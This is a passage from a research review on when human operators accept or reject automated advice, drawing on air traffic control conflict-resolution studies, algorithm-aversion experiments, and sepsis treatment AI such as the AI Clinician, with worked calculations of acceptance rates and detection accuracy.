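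The Italian result could still be consistent with a preference for familiar solutions, because the personal advice may have been a poor imitation of the controllers' own. When they saw only the recommended heading, the Italian controllers rated the optimised advice as more like their own solution than the personal advice was. The researchers had based the personal advice on only six attempts at each conflict, and most controllers had varied in which aircraft they turned, in which direction and by how much. If the imitation was poor, the result also shows how hard it is to build a system that provides familiar solutions.

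The optimised advice also differed between the two countries. In Italy it came early, used a small turn and left only a little more than the minimum separation. In Sweden it came later than most controllers would have acted and left about twice the minimum. Advice optimised for its designers' chosen goals is not necessarily better by a controller's standards. When the Swedish controllers disagreed with it, they may have been objecting to an unnecessarily large turn, not just an unfamiliar one.

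The researchers divided the controllers by how close their usual separation was to the optimised target. In the second Italian conflict, with the written explanation, the closer group typically left the target as it was, while the other group changed it by a median of 2.57 nautical miles. In the second Swedish conflict, the median changes were 1.05 nautical miles for the closer group and 3.24 for the other. The researchers made this comparison after noticing a pattern in the data. Seven measures, four experiments and three levels of transparency allowed 84 comparisons, of which about four would reach p < 0.05 by chance, and the researchers reported 11. The controller's preferred separation probably matters, but this is weaker evidence than a test planned in advance.

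Transparency had no overall effect, though in several cases agreement was lower when controllers saw more information. Westin and colleagues plausibly suggest that a controller who learns the system's target is 10.5 miles can see that she would have chosen 7. If her preference is close to the target, the same information can make her more comfortable with the advice. In the second Italian conflict, agreement rose with transparency for group advice but fell for personal and optimised advice. Agreement ratings cannot establish whether the extra information improves a controller's decisions, because that depends on whether the plan was sound, which the ratings don't measure.

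The guidelines that followed MAHALO are more favourable to personalised advice. Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues (2023), in *Learning for Air Traffic Management*, concluded that controllers are more likely to accept a system that adapts to their preferences, and that transparency is not required as long as the system is "doing the right thing". But they classify a system's action as "right" when it matches what the controller would do and "strange" when it does not. This does not account for a system that finds a better solution than the controller's, or one that copies her mistake. To judge either, she would need to know more than whether the solution looked familiar.

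### What operators give up when advice matches their own

*A Survey on Personalized Conflict Resolution Approaches in Air Traffic Control* (2025) covers 16 papers and also concludes that personalisation plays an important role in improving acceptance. The experimental evidence is narrower than the number of papers suggests, because many of them are about identifying or imitating controllers' strategies, and most of the experiments on acceptance come from the group behind MUFASA and MAHALO. The survey notes that the trainees' result was not significant and that MAHALO's results were inconsistent.

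If a system matches the controller so closely that it only recommends what she would have done anyway, she may accept its advice every time without handling the traffic any better. It could still save her a few seconds or some effort, but she would miss any improvement a different solution might have brought.

Advice that a controller accepts more often can still be worth less on average. Suppose an unfamiliar solution is better than her own by an amount G, and she accepts such solutions 56.6 per cent of the time, the rate for colleagues' solutions in MUFASA. The advice is then worth 0.566G on average. A compromise that looks more like her own solution might raise acceptance to 75 per cent, but it would have to keep at least 0.566/0.75, or about 75 per cent, of the improvement to be worth as much. If it kept only half, its average value would fall to 0.375G.

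This calculation assumes that the controller rejects good and mediocre advice equally often. If she mostly accepts large improvements and rejects small ones, the unfamiliar advice is worth more than calculated. The MUFASA results can't show whether controllers do this, because the study did not select colleagues' solutions for being better. An experiment would have to vary a solution's familiarity separately from how much it improved on the controller's own.

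The survey describes a compromise tried by Guleria and colleagues. Their system scored each possible solution on how closely it matched the controller's habits and on its efficiency, measured by travel time, then combined the two scores using adjustable weights. Controllers liked the matching advice best, followed closely by the compromise, and were less willing to accept the purely efficient advice. This suggests that a system can offer somewhat more efficient advice without losing much acceptance, although the survey does not include how much travel time the compromise saved.

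The advice could also change over time. Westin and colleagues proposed in 2015 that a new system could begin by closely matching each controller's own solutions, then move towards better ones as the controller came to trust it. They hoped it might eventually serve as a kind of trainer. The proposal addresses a real difficulty, because people may need to use a system before they trust it but may be unwilling to use it until they do. But the early trust would come from the system's agreement with the controller, not from evidence that it could find good unfamiliar solutions. Westin warns in his thesis that personalised systems can influence trust regardless of how well they perform.

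Matching can also weaken the operator's check on the system. Suppose a controller and a system must each choose between two turns, only one of which is safe, and each chooses correctly 90 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, they will both be right in 81 per cent of cases and both wrong in 1 per cent, so when they agree, the chance that they are right is 81/82, or about 99 per cent. If the system copies the controller, including her mistakes, they will always agree but be right only 90 per cent of the time. She might feel reassured by the agreement even though it gives her no new evidence that she is right.

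Advice tailored to one controller can also create problems for the rest of the team. Controllers hand traffic over to one another, and the next controller has to understand what the previous one was doing. Westin and colleagues pointed out in 2015 that a system adapting to each person might make this harder.

Cocchioni and colleagues suggest that a system should look for the best solution rather than mainly imitate the operator. It should take the operator's preferences into account where it can, and explain why its solution is better when it conflicts with them. For air traffic conflicts, they think the target separation is a suitable preference to adjust. That would let a controller avoid margins she considers excessive without the system having to copy everything else she does.

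### When the advice is wrong

Operators also have to catch bad advice, and preferring their own solutions does not ensure that they will. Borst, Bijsterbosch and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Ecological interface design* with 16 students and staff at Delft University of Technology who knew something about air traffic control but had never worked as controllers. The errors came from faulty position data, so the experiment tested responses to plain error, not to unfamiliar methods.

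Participants watched a simulated sector in which an automated system issued advisories. They had 30 seconds to accept or reject each one, after which the system would carry it out anyway. In some scenarios, one aircraft reported its position as 7.5 nautical miles behind where the radar showed it. A diagram of safe headings and speeds used the reported position, so it showed a gap that looked safe but would eventually bring two aircraft too close together. As a result, three of the four advisories in each of these scenarios were wrong.

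Participants often accepted the wrong advisories. Only three of the 16 rejected all or almost all of them, and two rejected none. Half used a version of the display that made it easier to see which aircraft caused each unsafe area of the diagram. In complex traffic, this group was significantly better at finding the faulty aircraft and explaining what was wrong with its data, but it did not reject significantly more of the wrong advisories.

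This was partly because some participants used the "accept" button to dismiss advisories. The simulator let them steer an aircraft by hand only after the system had issued an advisory for it. Ten of the 16 participants tried to control as many aircraft as they could, so they would accept an advisory and then steer the aircraft as they wanted. Rejecting the advisory would have given them the same control, but "accept" was the upper of the two buttons, which may have made it more convenient.

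Others noticed a fault but mistakenly thought it made the advice inefficient, by leaving too much or too little room between aircraft, so they accepted the advice and adjusted the heading afterwards. This led to more corrections later because they had not dealt with the real error. The record of approvals alone would show the same response from participants who missed the fault, misdiagnosed it, or found it but wanted to steer by hand.

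Operators may override a sound plan because it is unfamiliar, but they may also do so because they want to manage the traffic themselves, which complicates the evidence on unfamiliar advice. In scenarios without a fault, participants gave about 55 per cent more manual instructions than necessary. Borst and colleagues suggest that the display helped participants see alternatives to the system's solution, and that some were frustrated when they could not use them.

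Borst and colleagues describe an experiment by Burns on displays for power plants. People detected sensor failures fastest when the display kept related measurements relatively separate, but diagnosed them fastest and most accurately when it brought those measurements together. Participants controlled the process by hand, without a machine recommending what to do, so the experiment did not test how operators respond to unfamiliar plans.

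An operator of a power grid, a chemical plant or a data centre's cooling system may have much longer to consider a recommendation than the 15 seconds allowed in MUFASA. She might use that time to test an unfamiliar plan in a simulation or ask a colleague about it, or she might use it to find more reasons to keep to her usual method. The air traffic results do not show which she would do.

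## Algorithm aversion: rejecting advice because a machine gave it

The controllers in MUFASA believed that all the advisories came from one machine. They might have accepted more of the unfamiliar ones if they had thought a colleague was proposing them, but the experiment didn't test this. Psychologists have studied the effect of the source mainly by asking people to choose between a person's forecasts and a formula's.

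Algorithm aversion means preferring human judgement to an algorithm that performs as well or better. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey introduced the term in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015). They counted any evidence-based forecasting rule or formula as an algorithm, including a simple statistical model.

### Betting on a person or a model

In the first of their five studies, 361 people played business school admissions officers. They received information about real former students, such as test scores and work experience, and predicted each student's performance as a percentile of the class. A statistical model made predictions from the same information.

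The researchers divided the participants into four groups. One group made 15 predictions and learned the true results, another saw the model's 15 predictions and the results, and a third did both. The fourth group skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether their own predictions or the model's would determine their pay for all ten of the next students, at $1 for each prediction within 5 percentiles of the truth.

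The other studies changed the payment rule, the task or the human alternative. The model did better in all of them.

| Study | Participants | What they predicted | Alternative to the model | Model's average error | People's average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 361 | Student's percentile | Themselves | 22.1 | 26.6 |
| 2 | 206 | Student's percentile | Themselves | 22.6 | 28.6 |
| 3a | 410 | US state's rank for airline passengers | Themselves | 4.5 | 8.9 |
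| 3b | 1,036 | US state's rank for airline passengers | Themselves | 4.3 | 8.3 |
| 4 | 354 | Student's percentile | Another participant | 22.0 | 26.6 |

In Study 1, participants would have earned an average of $1.78 by betting on the model's predictions and $1.38 by betting on their own, so betting on themselves was a mistake, but cost them only about 40 cents.

In all four studies that varied whether participants saw the model's results, those who saw them were less likely to bet on the model. Seeing a person's results did not significantly reduce bets on the person. Of the participants who saw both sets of results, 83 per cent saw the model outperform the person. Even they were less likely to bet on the model than participants who had not seen its results, although this difference was not statistically significant in Study 3a.

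Confidence followed a similar pattern. In Study 1, participants who had seen no results rated their confidence in the model at 3.04 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's results. Participants' confidence in their own predictions was 2.70 among those who had not made any and 2.47 among those who had, a difference that could be due to chance. In every study, seeing the model's results reduced confidence in it, while seeing a person's larger errors reduced confidence in the person only in Study 4. Dietvorst and colleagues concluded that people tolerate errors from humans that they would not tolerate from an algorithm.

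Another of their measures makes this look less one-sided. In Study 3b, people with no experience of the task expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right and themselves to rank 17. The model actually got about 6 right, and people got about 2. Those who saw the model's results lowered their estimate for it to 15, and those who saw their own results lowered their estimate for themselves to 8. Both estimates fell by about half, so the model may have lost more support partly because people had expected so much of it at first.

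But disappointment can't be the whole explanation. *Understanding Algorithm Aversion* (2022) reports two experiments that varied the size of the errors in a similar forecasting task. Aversion disappeared as the AI's errors became smaller or the human forecaster's became larger. People turned against an AI when its error was larger than they would have expected from a person, but not merely because it did worse than they expected of it.

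### Why one error might count for more

Participants in the original studies also thought the model was better than people at avoiding obvious mistakes and weighing information consistently, but worse at learning from mistakes, improving with practice and finding underappreciated candidates. Someone who believes this has a reason to treat a machine's error differently from a person's, because she expects the machine to repeat the error and the person to learn from it.

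The psychologist Tania Lombrozo made a similar argument in an essay for public radio, *Embrace Your Inner Algorithm* (2015). If people assume an algorithm follows a simple fixed rule, an error suggests the rule is bad, whereas a human error has many possible explanations. She also questioned the word "aversion", since people may think their own method is better than the computer's. They were wrong about that in these studies, but that mistake is different from disliking machines.

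Some people may also prefer a less reliable forecaster for the chance of an excellent forecast. In experiments by Dietvorst and Soaham Bharti, participants felt a larger difference between a perfect forecast and one off by 2 than between forecasts off by 10 and 12, according to Chicago Booth, the business school where Dietvorst now works.

This could favour the worse forecaster. If an error feels as bad as its square root, for example, a model that always misses by 4 has a felt error of 2. A person who is exactly right half the time and misses by 10 the other half has an average felt error of about 1.6. She seems better than the model, even though her true average error is 5 and the model's is 4. Dietvorst and Bharti found that people became more likely to choose their own forecasts as the outcome became harder to predict, even when they recognised that the algorithm was better on average.

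This does not fully explain the 2015 results, because participants thought the model was more likely than a person to make a perfect prediction, and many still bet against it. But it could affect approval, since a reviewer who hopes for an ideal plan might reject a good one and end up with something worse.

### When people prefer the algorithm

*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found the opposite preference by giving people identical advice under different labels. In one experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, saw advice of 163 pounds and could then change their answer. The advice was an average of many people's guesses, so the researchers could truthfully attribute it either to other people or to an algorithm. On average, participants moved their guesses 45% of the way toward the advice when they thought it came from an algorithm and 30% when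 they thought it came from people.

The result was similar for forecasts of songs' chart positions (0.37 and 0.21) and of how much one stranger would like another on a date (0.38 and 0.26). Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the result of the dating experiment, and on average the researchers expected people to give more weight to the human advice.

The two sets of results are compatible. Logg's participants had not seen the algorithm make any mistakes, and the comparable groups in Dietvorst's studies, who had seen no results, either preferred the model or were about evenly split. Dietvorst's studies found aversion after people saw the model make errors, but later researchers have often miscited them as showing that people avoid algorithms in general.

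People's willingness to use an algorithm also depends on whose judgement it would replace. Logg and colleagues repeated the airline task without showing anyone's past results. In this version, 88 per cent chose the algorithm over another participant's judgement, but only 66 per cent chose it over their own. Confidence in the algorithm was nearly the same in both groups, but people had more confidence in themselves than in a stranger. An overseer who rejects a machine's plan in favour of her own may therefore be doing so because she is confident in her own judgement, which would also lead her to reject a colleague's plan.

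Expertise made people less willing to take advice from either algorithms or humans. Logg and colleagues compared forecasts by 301 members of the public and 70 professionals in American national security, on questions such as whether Britain would begin the formal process of leaving the European Union by a certain date. The public gave algorithmic advice more weight than human advice, while the professionals largely ignored both. When given algorithmic advice, the professionals made less accurate forecasts than the public because the public used it more.

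The same reluctance can help when advice is wrong. *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (Zewe) describes an MIT study in which a language model gave diagnostic advice. Non-experts tended to trust the advice even when it was wrong, while clinicians were more likely to notice the mistakes.

Whether a task seems subjective has a less consistent effect. Logg and colleagues note earlier findings that people preferred their friends' recommendations of books, films and jokes to a computer's, but their own participants preferred an algorithm's advice about romantic attraction. The results may differ because friends can know what someone finds funny, whereas none of the advisers in the dating experiment knew the couple.

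People can prefer an algorithm's advice to a person's and still give it too little weight. In a further experiment, Logg and colleagues told 671 people that their advice came either from one randomly chosen person or from an algorithm that combined 314 people's estimates. If everyone's errors are independent and equally large, the best weight is again 0.5 for one person's advice, but 314/315, or nearly 1, for the average of 314 people's estimates. Participants gave the person's advice a weight of 0.24 and the algorithm's 0.34, which fell short of the best weights by 0.26 and 0.66 respectively.

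### What later evidence supports

At least one direct replication has also found the effect of seeing errors. *Replication report resources*, a university course page, lists the original difference in Study 3b as about 14 percentage points. The only published replication it lists, by Jung and Seiter in 2021, found an effect of similar size.

Evidence for a general dislike of AI is weaker. *Not all AI is created equal* (2025) combined 440 results from 76,142 people and found that they responded less favourably to AI than to a human, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. With a difference of that size, a person judging a human would respond more favourably than a person judging an AI about 56 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if the source made no difference.

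Results vary widely around this average. The analysis's full statistical output, *Descriptive Statistics*, gives a range of −1.20 to 0.78 for the effect a new study might find, which includes both strong aversion and strong appreciation. The table shows the average effect under some of the conditions that matter for approval.

| Condition | Average effect |
|---|---|
| Human alternative is an expert | −0.27 |
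| Human alternative is not an expert | 0.01 |
| AI has extensive autonomy | −0.28 |
| AI has limited autonomy | −0.05 |
| Subjective task | −0.26 |
| Objective task | −0.19 |
| Studies from 2015 to 2019 | −0.42 |
| Studies from 2020 onwards | −0.12 |

Logg's participants mostly compared an algorithm with ordinary people rather than experts, which helps explain why they preferred the algorithm. A controller or doctor usually compares a machine with an expert, often herself. But she also keeps control over the decision, and people showed little aversion to AI with limited autonomy. The difference between subjective and objective tasks could easily be due to chance.

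Aversion seems to have declined over time, although researchers also changed which systems they studied and what questions they asked. Only 15 per cent of the results measured what people did; the rest recorded attitudes or intentions. Participants mostly responded as consumers, and a patient's opinion of an AI doctor is limited evidence about how a doctor would review an AI's plan.

MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) describes a second large analysis, which covered 163 studies. It found that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than a human and the task does not require attention to individual circumstances. Otherwise, they prefer the human. This fits people's tendency to favour AI for sorting large datasets but not for medical diagnosis. The two analyses disagree about robots. MIT's account reports more appreciation for physical robots than for intangible algorithms, while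 *Not all AI is created equal* found robots the least popular form of AI, with an effect of −0.83 based on only 13 results.

Researchers have also tried to reduce aversion, for instance by letting people adjust an algorithm's output. *Interaction Context is Key* (2025) pooled 32 experiments on such measures and found a modest overall effect of 0.23.

Language models can show a similar preference when they act as judges. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026) asked several models to rate their trust in human and algorithmic advisers. All rated humans higher, by 5 to 31 points, with an average gap of 16 points for larger models and 21 for smaller ones. These were stated ratings, and the models included Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, which are now well out of date. Still, a developer who uses one AI system to review another's plans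 should not assume that the source won't affect the review.

### Feeling that one understands a person

People may also reject a machine's advice because they do not understand how it reached its answer. In a 2019 study of joke recommendations by Yeomans and colleagues, people preferred human recommenders to a computer system that was better at predicting what they would find funny, partly because they thought the human process was easier to understand.

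In five experiments with 2,699 people, Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge's *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence* (2021) found that participants thought they understood a human doctor's decisions better than an algorithm's, but their understanding of the doctor was partly an illusion. Boston University's *Understanding and utilizing algorithmic-based healthcare services* describes both as black boxes in practice, and notes that people were less willing to use the algorithm because it was the only one they recognised as a black box.

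Psychologists call this an illusion of explanatory depth. To reveal it, they commonly ask someone to rate how well she understands a process, explain it step by step, and then rate her understanding again. Her rating usually falls once she discovers the gaps. A patient might say that a dermatologist "looks at the mole and knows from experience" whether it is dangerous, but that is no more detailed than saying that an algorithm compares the mole with thousands of others.

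If the same illusion affects overseers, they may demand a full explanation from a machine while accepting a colleague's plan that they could not explain either. Some of this difference would be reasonable. A controller has the same training as her colleagues, has seen them work, and can ask them about an odd instruction, so she has good reason to trust a colleague's plan even if she overestimates how well she understands it.

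This research is about opaque algorithms, which don't necessarily use unfamiliar methods. For example, a patient may be unable to follow how an algorithm assesses a mole even when it examines the same features as her doctor.

### Separating the source from the method

Most experiments on algorithm aversion compare a human with a machine in a job that humans usually do. The machine is therefore also the less conventional choice, so people may be reacting to it because it is a machine or because it is less conventional. Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler (2025) varied these two factors separately in *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors*.

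Their 1,199 participants read about either college admissions or quality control for loudspeakers. In each scenario, the conventional decision-maker was a person for some participants and an algorithm for others. The researchers told participants that this decision-maker had done the job for ten years, was the choice of 85 per cent of the industry and was essential to the system. Participants then read that either the person or the algorithm had failed a test, missing 16 of 30 students who would not graduate or 12 of 30 faulty speakers. Finally, they recommended either a person or an algorithm for future use.

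| Scenario | Conventional choice | Recommended the person after the person's errors | Recommended the algorithm after the algorithm's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admissions | Person | 55.5% | 10.8% |
| Admissions | Algorithm | 18.0% | 19.3% |
| Loudspeakers | Person | 48.3% | 6.0% |
| Loudspeakers | Algorithm | 7.2% | 30.7% |

Participants were far more forgiving of the person than of the algorithm when the person was the conventional choice. When the algorithm was the conventional choice, that difference disappeared in admissions, and participants were more forgiving of the algorithm for loudspeakers. On average across the rows for each scenario, being conventional raised the chance of a recommendation by 23 percentage points in admissions and 33 for loudspeakers, while being human raised it by 22 points in admissions and 9 for loudspeakers.

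However, participants rated the algorithm's errors as more serious and worrying than the same errors made by the person, even when they were willing to keep using the algorithm. The difference was about half a point on a six-point scale, while being unconventional added only about a quarter of a point.

The scenarios were hypothetical, and the researchers had not preregistered their analysis. Participants also had practical reasons to favour the conventional choice, since ten years of use suggests it works and replacing something essential could be costly. The study varied who normally made the decision, but it never described an unfamiliar way of making it.

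Logg and colleagues varied the source of identical advice, whereas MUFASA varied the solution while keeping its apparent source the same, so neither can show whether people penalise an unfamiliar method more when it comes from a machine. Researchers could test this by giving controllers equally sound advisories, half using a familiar method and half an unfamiliar one, and attributing half of each kind to a colleague and half to a machine. If controllers rejected the unfamiliar advisories equally often under both labels, greater trust in machines would do little to make them accept unfamiliar plans.

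## Doctors judging treatment plans that have no agreed right answer

In the forecasting experiments, researchers could compare every prediction with what happened. A doctor reviewing a treatment plan often can't check it this way, even afterwards, because she sees how the patient did on one treatment but not on the alternative. Diagnosis is easier to study because a tumour is either there or not, so experiments can count how often doctors copy an AI system's errors. Much of the research on treatment plans concerns sepsis, a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs.

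Sepsis can lower a patient's blood pressure until her organs no longer get enough blood. Doctors can raise it with intravenous fluids or with vasopressors, which are drugs that narrow the blood vessels. Excess fluid can build up in the lungs, and vasopressors can disturb the heart's rhythm. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues, 2026) explains that it is still unclear whether to start vasopressors early or to give fluids first. Guidelines recommend starting with fluids and adding vasopressors if the pressure stays low, but they allow doctors to choose a different approach.

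### The AI Clinician

*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018) describes a program that recommends doses of fluid and vasopressor. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues developed it from the records of 17,083 intensive-care admissions at a teaching hospital in Boston. The program divides a patient's stay into four-hour steps. At each step, it uses measurements such as blood pressure and blood test results to assign the patient to one of 750 states, each grouping patients in a similar condition. It then chooses one of five dose levels for each treatment, including zero, which makes 25 possible actions.

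The records show how often patients in one state moved to another after each action. The researchers set a reward of +100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if she had died, and used reinforcement learning to find the actions with the highest expected reward. The value of taking action a in state s is

Q(s, a) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) [R(s′) + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

The sum runs over the states s′ that might come next. T is the probability of reaching each one, R is the reward for reaching it, and the last term is the value of the best action available in that state. The factor γ, set at 0.99, makes later rewards count slightly less. The program recommends the action with the highest Q.

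This reward doesn't favour what doctors usually do. But the researchers excluded actions that doctors had rarely taken in a given state, because the records contained too little data about them. The AI Clinician can therefore recommend something unusual for a particular patient, but only a treatment that doctors have tried before. Its advice is less strange to doctors than AlphaGo's move 37 was to the commentators.

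The researchers then tested the program on records of 79,073 admissions elsewhere. On average, it recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors had given. It recommended vasopressors 30 per cent of the time, whereas doctors had given them 17 per cent of the time. Patients whose actual doses were close to its recommendations had the lowest death rate.

That is weaker evidence than it sounds. Suppose a doctor notices that a patient looks grey and exhausted and gives her a large dose of vasopressor, but she dies. The record contains the dose and the death but not how she looked, so a program may learn that large doses are dangerous. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a review of such tools, points out that these methods assume the records include everything that influenced both treatment and outcome, which is rarely true.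 It recommends treating most of their output as hypotheses.

According to Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues, hospitals have not adopted any AI systems that recommend sepsis treatments, partly because of concerns about bias and partly because the systems do not fit how experts make these decisions. A doctor can therefore doubt the AI Clinician's advice without ignoring proof that it saves lives.

### Accepting part of a plan

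In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the AI Clinician from newer records and showed its advice to 24 intensive-care clinicians. Each clinician treated four patients on screen, one without advice and three with it, while thinking aloud. They decided whether to increase, reduce or maintain each of the two treatments. The researchers grouped the clinicians by how they responded to the advice.

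| Pattern | Clinicians | Response to the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 7 | Made every decision without it |
| Negotiate | 12 | Accepted some parts and changed, delayed or rejected others |
| Consider | 3 | Either followed it completely or overrode it, depending on the case |
| Rely | 2 | Accepted at least part of it every time |

The clinicians' decisions fully matched the program's in about 42 per cent of cases with advice and 33 per cent without. Only 24 decisions were made without advice, so the difference amounts to about two decisions. The advice may still have had an effect, because clinicians chose what most senior doctors had chosen unaided in 63 per cent of cases without advice and 50 per cent with it. Of the 36 decisions with advice that departed from the senior doctors' choice, only six fully matched the program's.

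The researchers picked patients for whom the program's recommendation differed from what most doctors had done in the records. But for two of the four patients, most senior doctors in the study chose what the program recommended without seeing its advice. The study therefore covers both familiar and unfamiliar recommendations.

When the advice was unfamiliar, clinicians often judged it against the guidelines. Eight said during the session that they expected the program to follow those guidelines. One was advised to start vasopressors without giving fluids and objected that "we never jump straight to vasopressors". Sivaraman and colleagues note that nobody could know whether the program was right, and that some evidence favours starting vasopressors early.

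Other strange advice came from the way the AI Clinician was built. It could recommend 75 millilitres of fluid over four hours, which one clinician compared to "sprinkling water on her". Its dose levels come from dividing past doses into equal-sized groups, and because patients receive little fluid in most four-hour periods, several of the levels are tiny. The clinician had good reason to doubt that this number reflected a discovery about sepsis.

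The twelve clinicians who negotiated made 36 decisions with advice, and in 14 they accepted the recommendation for fluids or for vasopressors but not both. Accepting only one can undermine a plan whose parts depend on each other. The table gives invented Q values for a patient with low blood pressure.

| | No vasopressor | Some vasopressor |
|---|---|---|
| A little fluid | 40 | 80 (program's plan) |
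| A lot of fluid | 70 (doctor's plan) | 60 |

A doctor who accepts the smaller amount of fluid but refuses the vasopressor ends up at 40, which is worse than either her own plan or the program's. She has left the patient's blood pressure largely untreated, though she may feel that she has compromised with the program.

Delay has a similar effect. Some clinicians agreed with a recommendation to start vasopressors but wanted to see first whether fluids would work. The program's estimate of an action's value (its Q value) also assumes that the program will choose all the later doses. If a doctor follows the program for four hours and then returns to her usual practice, the estimate no longer applies to the patient's treatment.

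Negotiating can also improve a plan, because the doctor may have information that the program lacks. Eleven of the 24 clinicians said they would want to gather more information at the bedside. For example, a doctor can raise the patient's legs, which sends blood back towards the heart, to see whether the patient would respond to more fluid. This test helps the doctor judge an unfamiliar dose by its likely effect on the patient, instead of having to rely on whether the doctor would have chosen it.

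### Stopping unsafe doses

In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) tested whether doctors would stop dangerous AI advice. They put 38 intensive-care doctors in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each doctor saw six patients with sepsis, for a total of 228 trials. In each trial, doctors examined the patient, prescribed doses for the next hour, saw an AI recommendation and could then revise their prescription. Finally, they said whether they would stop the recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out automatically.

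The researchers wrote all the recommendations themselves, but told the doctors that the AI had performed well on past records. Each doctor received four safe recommendations and two unsafe ones. One unsafe recommendation was to sharply increase the vasopressor dose for a patient with infected, leaking heart valves.

The doctors stopped 83 per cent of the unsafe recommendations and 29 per cent of the safe ones. These rates give

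d′ = z(0.83) − z(0.29) ≈ 0.95 + 0.55 = 1.5

The doctors could therefore tell the two kinds of advice apart, and they leaned slightly towards stopping it (c ≈ −0.2).

The figure for unsafe advice rises to 92 per cent if it includes doctors who did not stop the recommendation but asked for a senior colleague's opinion, though the increase was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). The paper's abstract compares this 92 per cent with 29 per cent for safe advice, but the 29 per cent leaves out requests for help. Doctors asked for help after 36 per cent of safe recommendations, so they stopped or escalated between 36 and 65 per cent of them, depending on how often they did both. That puts d′ between 1.0 and 1.8. Asking for help caught more unsafe advice, but it may not have made doctors any better at telling unsafe advice from safe advice.

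A third of the advice in the experiment was unsafe, far more than a hospital would tolerate. The table shows the results for 1,000 recommendations if doctors still stopped 83 per cent of unsafe advice and 29 per cent of safe advice.

| Share of advice that is unsafe | Unsafe recommendations stopped | Safe recommendations stopped | Share of stops that hit safe advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% (as in the experiment) | 277 | 193 | 41% |
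| 5% | 42 | 276 | 87% |
| 1% | 8 | 287 | 97% |

If 5 per cent of the advice were unsafe, about 87 per cent of the recommendations doctors stopped would be safe. Compared with letting the machine carry out everything, their review would prevent the harm from about 42 unsafe doses and lose the benefit of about 276 safe ones. It would still be worthwhile if an unsafe dose did more than 6.6 times as much harm as a safe one did good. Doctors might stop fewer safe recommendations once they learned that unsafe ones were rare, but they would then probably miss more unsafe ones.

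Doctors could also reject advice and still be influenced by it. They changed their prescriptions in 46 per cent of trials after seeing the recommendation. How far they moved towards the advice, measured as "weight on advice", did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe recommendations.

The nurse then tried up to three times to change each doctor's mind about one unsafe recommendation. Only two of the 38 doctors, both junior, gave in and let through a recommendation they had meant to stop.

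### New and better, or new and harmful

Both the improvements and the harmful mistakes of a system like the AI Clinician can look unfamiliar to doctors. Festor and colleagues describe a "mysterious oracle dilemma", in which the system gives better advice on average but is sometimes wrong, and the doctor may not know why it recommends what it does. They suggest that she think critically about whether a recommendation is reasonable. But her idea of a reasonable dose comes from the practice the system is supposed to improve on.

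The simulation could not test whether doctors can make this distinction, because it included no recommendations that looked extreme but were better than usual care. The unsafe recommendations were extreme overdoses or underdoses, which the researchers had designed to seem inappropriate to most clinicians. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, a companion paper on where 19 of the same doctors looked, reports that colleagues who tried out the cases beforehand agreed with the safe and unsafe labels 93 per cent of the time. A doctor could therefore do well by stopping whatever looked odd. The researchers acknowledge that the 83 per cent is probably too high for subtler errors.

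Experts can also disagree with common practice about which doses are dangerous. In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) used expert opinion and earlier research to define four hazards, such as giving no vasopressor and little or no fluid to a patient with low blood pressure. In the hospital records, doctors had done this on 54 per cent of the occasions when a patient's pressure was very low. Some of these decisions may have been mistakes, but the patients tended to be less ill in other ways, and the doctors may have deliberately tolerated the low pressure.

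The AI Clinician chose the hazardous action less often than doctors in three of the four situations, with no significant difference in the fourth. The researchers then retrained it with a penalty for hazardous actions. Across all the records, such actions made up 2.2 per cent of doctors' decisions and 1.9 per cent of the retrained program's. A penalty like this can reduce the number of obviously dangerous recommendations that reviewers see. The remaining bad advice is likely to be harder to recognise, so reviewers might stop a smaller share of it than the doctors did in the simulation.

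### Improving on poor advice

Doctors may want help most with complicated patients. *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* describes five clinicians who were sceptical of AI for routine early steps in treating sepsis but more open to it for later decisions about fluids and vasopressors. A sample of five can only illustrate this preference. A larger study suggests, however, that AI advice may be weakest in these cases.

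Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) studied a different sepsis program in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*. The program finds the 100 most similar cases in past records and recommends the treatment with the lowest death rate among them. In the records of 6,928 other patients, its recommendations appeared better than the doctors' decisions overall. They no longer appeared better when patients had many abnormal test results or when the plausible treatments were very different from one another.

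The researchers then ran a randomised experiment with 228 American critical-care doctors and six complicated cases. Each doctor saw one of three kinds of advice and treated one randomly chosen case without advice. Five experts had already rated every possible treatment without seeing the program's advice, and the researchers counted a decision as optimal if the experts had rated it highest for that case.

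| Advice shown | Optimal decisions | Expected if doctors always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | Not applicable |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Doctors who saw a single recommendation did far better than they would have by following it. They also did significantly better than those who saw options to avoid. Their lead of nine percentage points over unaided decisions was not statistically significant (p = 0.077), so the experiment does not show that poor advice is better than none.

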